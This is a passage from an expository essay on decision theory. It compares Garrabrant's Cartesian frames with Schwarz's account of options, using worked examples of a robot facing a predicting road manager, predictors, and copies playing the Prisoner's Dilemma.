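$$\mathrm{Ensure}(C) = \{\,S \subseteq W : \text{for some } a \in A,\ a \cdot e \in S \text{ for every } e \in E\,\}$$

The agent can *prevent* $S$ if some row lies entirely outside $S$, and *controls* $S$ if it can both ensure and prevent it. It can *observe* $S$ if, for any two rows, there is a row that matches the first when the world is in $S$ and the second when it is not. For example, an agent that can see the weather can choose to carry an umbrella if it rains and go without one if it doesn't.

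A frame can include worlds in which the agent never exists. In one of Garrabrant's examples, a meteor may hit the earth before the agent is born, so every cell in the meteor column contains the same world. The agent controls nothing in this frame, because it can't prevent the meteor. It can still ensure that *if* there is no meteor, it has an umbrella. An operation called *assuming* deletes the meteor column, and the agent then controls whether it has an umbrella.

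### Two frames for the same robot

To apply this to the robot, suppose that the short road is flooded exactly when the sluice is open, and that the manager opens the sluice exactly when he predicts that the robot will go short. There are four worlds. One frame divides them by road and sluice:

| | Sluice open | Sluice shut |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | short, flooded | short, dry |
| **Long** | long, flooded | long, dry |

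Another divides them by what the program does and whether the manager is right:

| | Manager predicts rightly | Manager predicts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Program goes short** | short, flooded | short, dry |
| **Program goes long** | long, dry | long, flooded |

Each row contains the same worlds in both frames, so the robot can ensure the same things in both. It can ensure that it goes short, that it goes long, or anything that follows from one of these, but it can't ensure that the short road is dry. Jeffrey's theory would treat the two frames alike, since "I go short" is the same proposition in each, but the frames differ in what stays fixed when the robot's choice changes.

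We can see the difference by assuming that the manager is right. In the second frame, this deletes the right-hand column. The robot can then ensure a flood by going short and prevent one by going long, so it controls a sluice that the manager set last night. The first frame has no column for a correct prediction. If the manager couldn't be wrong, the only possible worlds would be "short, flooded" and "long, dry", but the first frame would also need a world for "short, sluice shut".

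The second frame has its own difficulty if the robot can see the short road before choosing. In the first frame, we can add the option of going short if the road is dry and long if it is flooded. The new row contains "long, flooded" and "short, dry", the two worlds in which the manager is wrong, so a robot that can see the road can ensure that he is wrong. We can't add this option to the second frame, because no world in the column where he is right fits it. Garrabrant proves more generally that an agent can't observe anything it controls if the environment has at least one option.

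Garrabrant and colleagues also explain how to make a frame coarser by merging worlds. If we care only about what kind of trip the robot has, "long, flooded" and "long, dry" merge into "slow trip". The frames then have identical entries:

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | stuck (0) | quick trip (10) |
| **Long** | slow trip (6) | slow trip (6) |

The recommendation now depends on the probability of the left column. The robot's original beliefs give "sluice open" a probability of 0.3 and "the manager is right" a probability of 0.24 + 0.54 = 0.78. With these probabilities, the short road is worth 7 in the first frame and 2.2 in the second. The second figure is lower than the evidential value of 4 because the manager is right 60 percent of the time when the robot takes the short road and 90 percent when it takes the long one. If we use the probability of each column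 *given* the robot's choice, the short road is worth 4 in both frames.

Garrabrant and colleagues left it to later work to add probabilities to the environment. As the robot example illustrates, this would require deciding whether the probability of a column may depend on the row, which is where the evidential and causal rules disagree.

### Predictors and copies

Schwarz's proposal puts the boundary in the agent's own reasoning. The robot has one set of motor commands, fixed by its designer or evolutionary history, and has to use them to make any choice. With Cartesian frames, whoever is describing the situation draws the boundary, and can draw it differently for different purposes.

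The proposals can also be combined. Schwarz suggests turning option propositions into Savage's functions from states to outcomes by finding states in which the agent is certain what each option *would* lead to. With commands as rows and these states as columns, we have a Cartesian frame. He adds in a footnote that evidential decision theorists might prefer "will" to "would". In the robot example, both frames qualify with "will", but only the frame with the sluice qualifies with "would". If the manager is right and the robot selects the short road, it *will* meet a flood. But if the manager has correctly predicted "long", a causal theorist will deny that the robot *would* meet a flood if it went short, since the sluice would still be shut.

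Demski and Garrabrant had objected that an agent still has to decide where to draw the line around itself when the world contains predictors or copies of it. Schwarz answers by telling the agent to ignore what would have led to its choice. The sluice is already open or shut, so the robot should use 0.3 and take the short road.

However, the robot's method of learning doesn't guarantee this answer. If the robot learns from its ordinary choices, it may record flooding as a result of the command, just as the AIXI-style robot may. Random trials that the manager can't foresee would show no such connection. Somebody has to decide which record describes the command's effects.

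Schwarz defends his design by saying that the robot has no influence over the past. This defense works well for Jack and the limousine, but the manager reads the robot's program. If an engineer installs a program that takes the short road, the trip is worth 4 on average, while a program that takes the long road gets 6. The engineer acts before the manager does, so even a causal decision theorist would advise her to install the long-road program. Once the manager has set the sluice, the same theorist would still tell the robot to take the short road. So how to design a robot doesn't settle how the robot should reason, at least when others can read the design.

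Schwarz sets aside predictors that interfere with a decision. Suppose you suspect that a demon will strike you down if he sees that you are about to decide to turn left. Intuitively, that is a reason not to decide to turn left. But if you do decide to, the demon can't have stopped you, so the probability of being struck down given that decision is 0, and the calculation leaves out the danger. Schwarz finds this worrying and is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions. The road manager doesn't prevent any decision, so this restriction doesn't exclude the robot's problem.

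Copies raise the question in another form. Suppose two robots run the same program and play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. At least three frames describe the four possible worlds:

| Agent | Its options | What the environment settles |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | cooperate or defect | what the other robot does |
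| The pair as a team | all four combinations | nothing |
| The shared program | both cooperate or both defect | nothing |

Garrabrant and colleagues define operations that connect these frames. If we start with the team and *externalize* one robot's choice, which means moving it into the environment, we get the frame for the other robot alone. If the team instead *commits* to making matching choices, we get the frame for the program. In their terminology, the single robot and the program are both *subagents* of the team. Standard dualistic models have trouble representing agents that overlap like this.

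The best option depends on the choice of frame. In the single robot's frame, defecting is better by 2 if the other robot cooperates and by 1 if the other defects. In the program's frame, cooperating gets each robot 3 and defecting gets each 1. The theory relates these descriptions precisely but has no rule for choosing between them. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant says that he is not trying to say what an agent should do, and that he assumes the agent can choose freely among its options.

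Schwarz's definition implies an answer for copies. An option proposition stands for a control state that the agent's own mechanism produces. If one processor steered two bodies by radio, the movements of both would result from its command. If two processors run the same code in separate rooms, each is part of the other's environment, and each robot should defect. This is the causal decision theorist's answer, and it depends on the assumption that only causal influence counts as control. Someone who thinks a robot should choose for all its copies will reject that assumption.

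Garrabrant doubts that we should use one "true" set of variables to describe the world, though he doesn't argue for this in the post. He says his doubt comes from problems like *agent simulates predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor predicted. The prediction was made earlier in time, but in the order of reasoning it may depend on a choice the agent hasn't yet made.

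His next project, finite factored sets, dealt with time and causal order more directly. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, introduces it with a game of chess in which my guess about your next move influences my move, which then influences your next move. He aimed to model such dependencies without treating belief or agency as primitive. The framework does not include a rule for where an agent should draw its own boundary.
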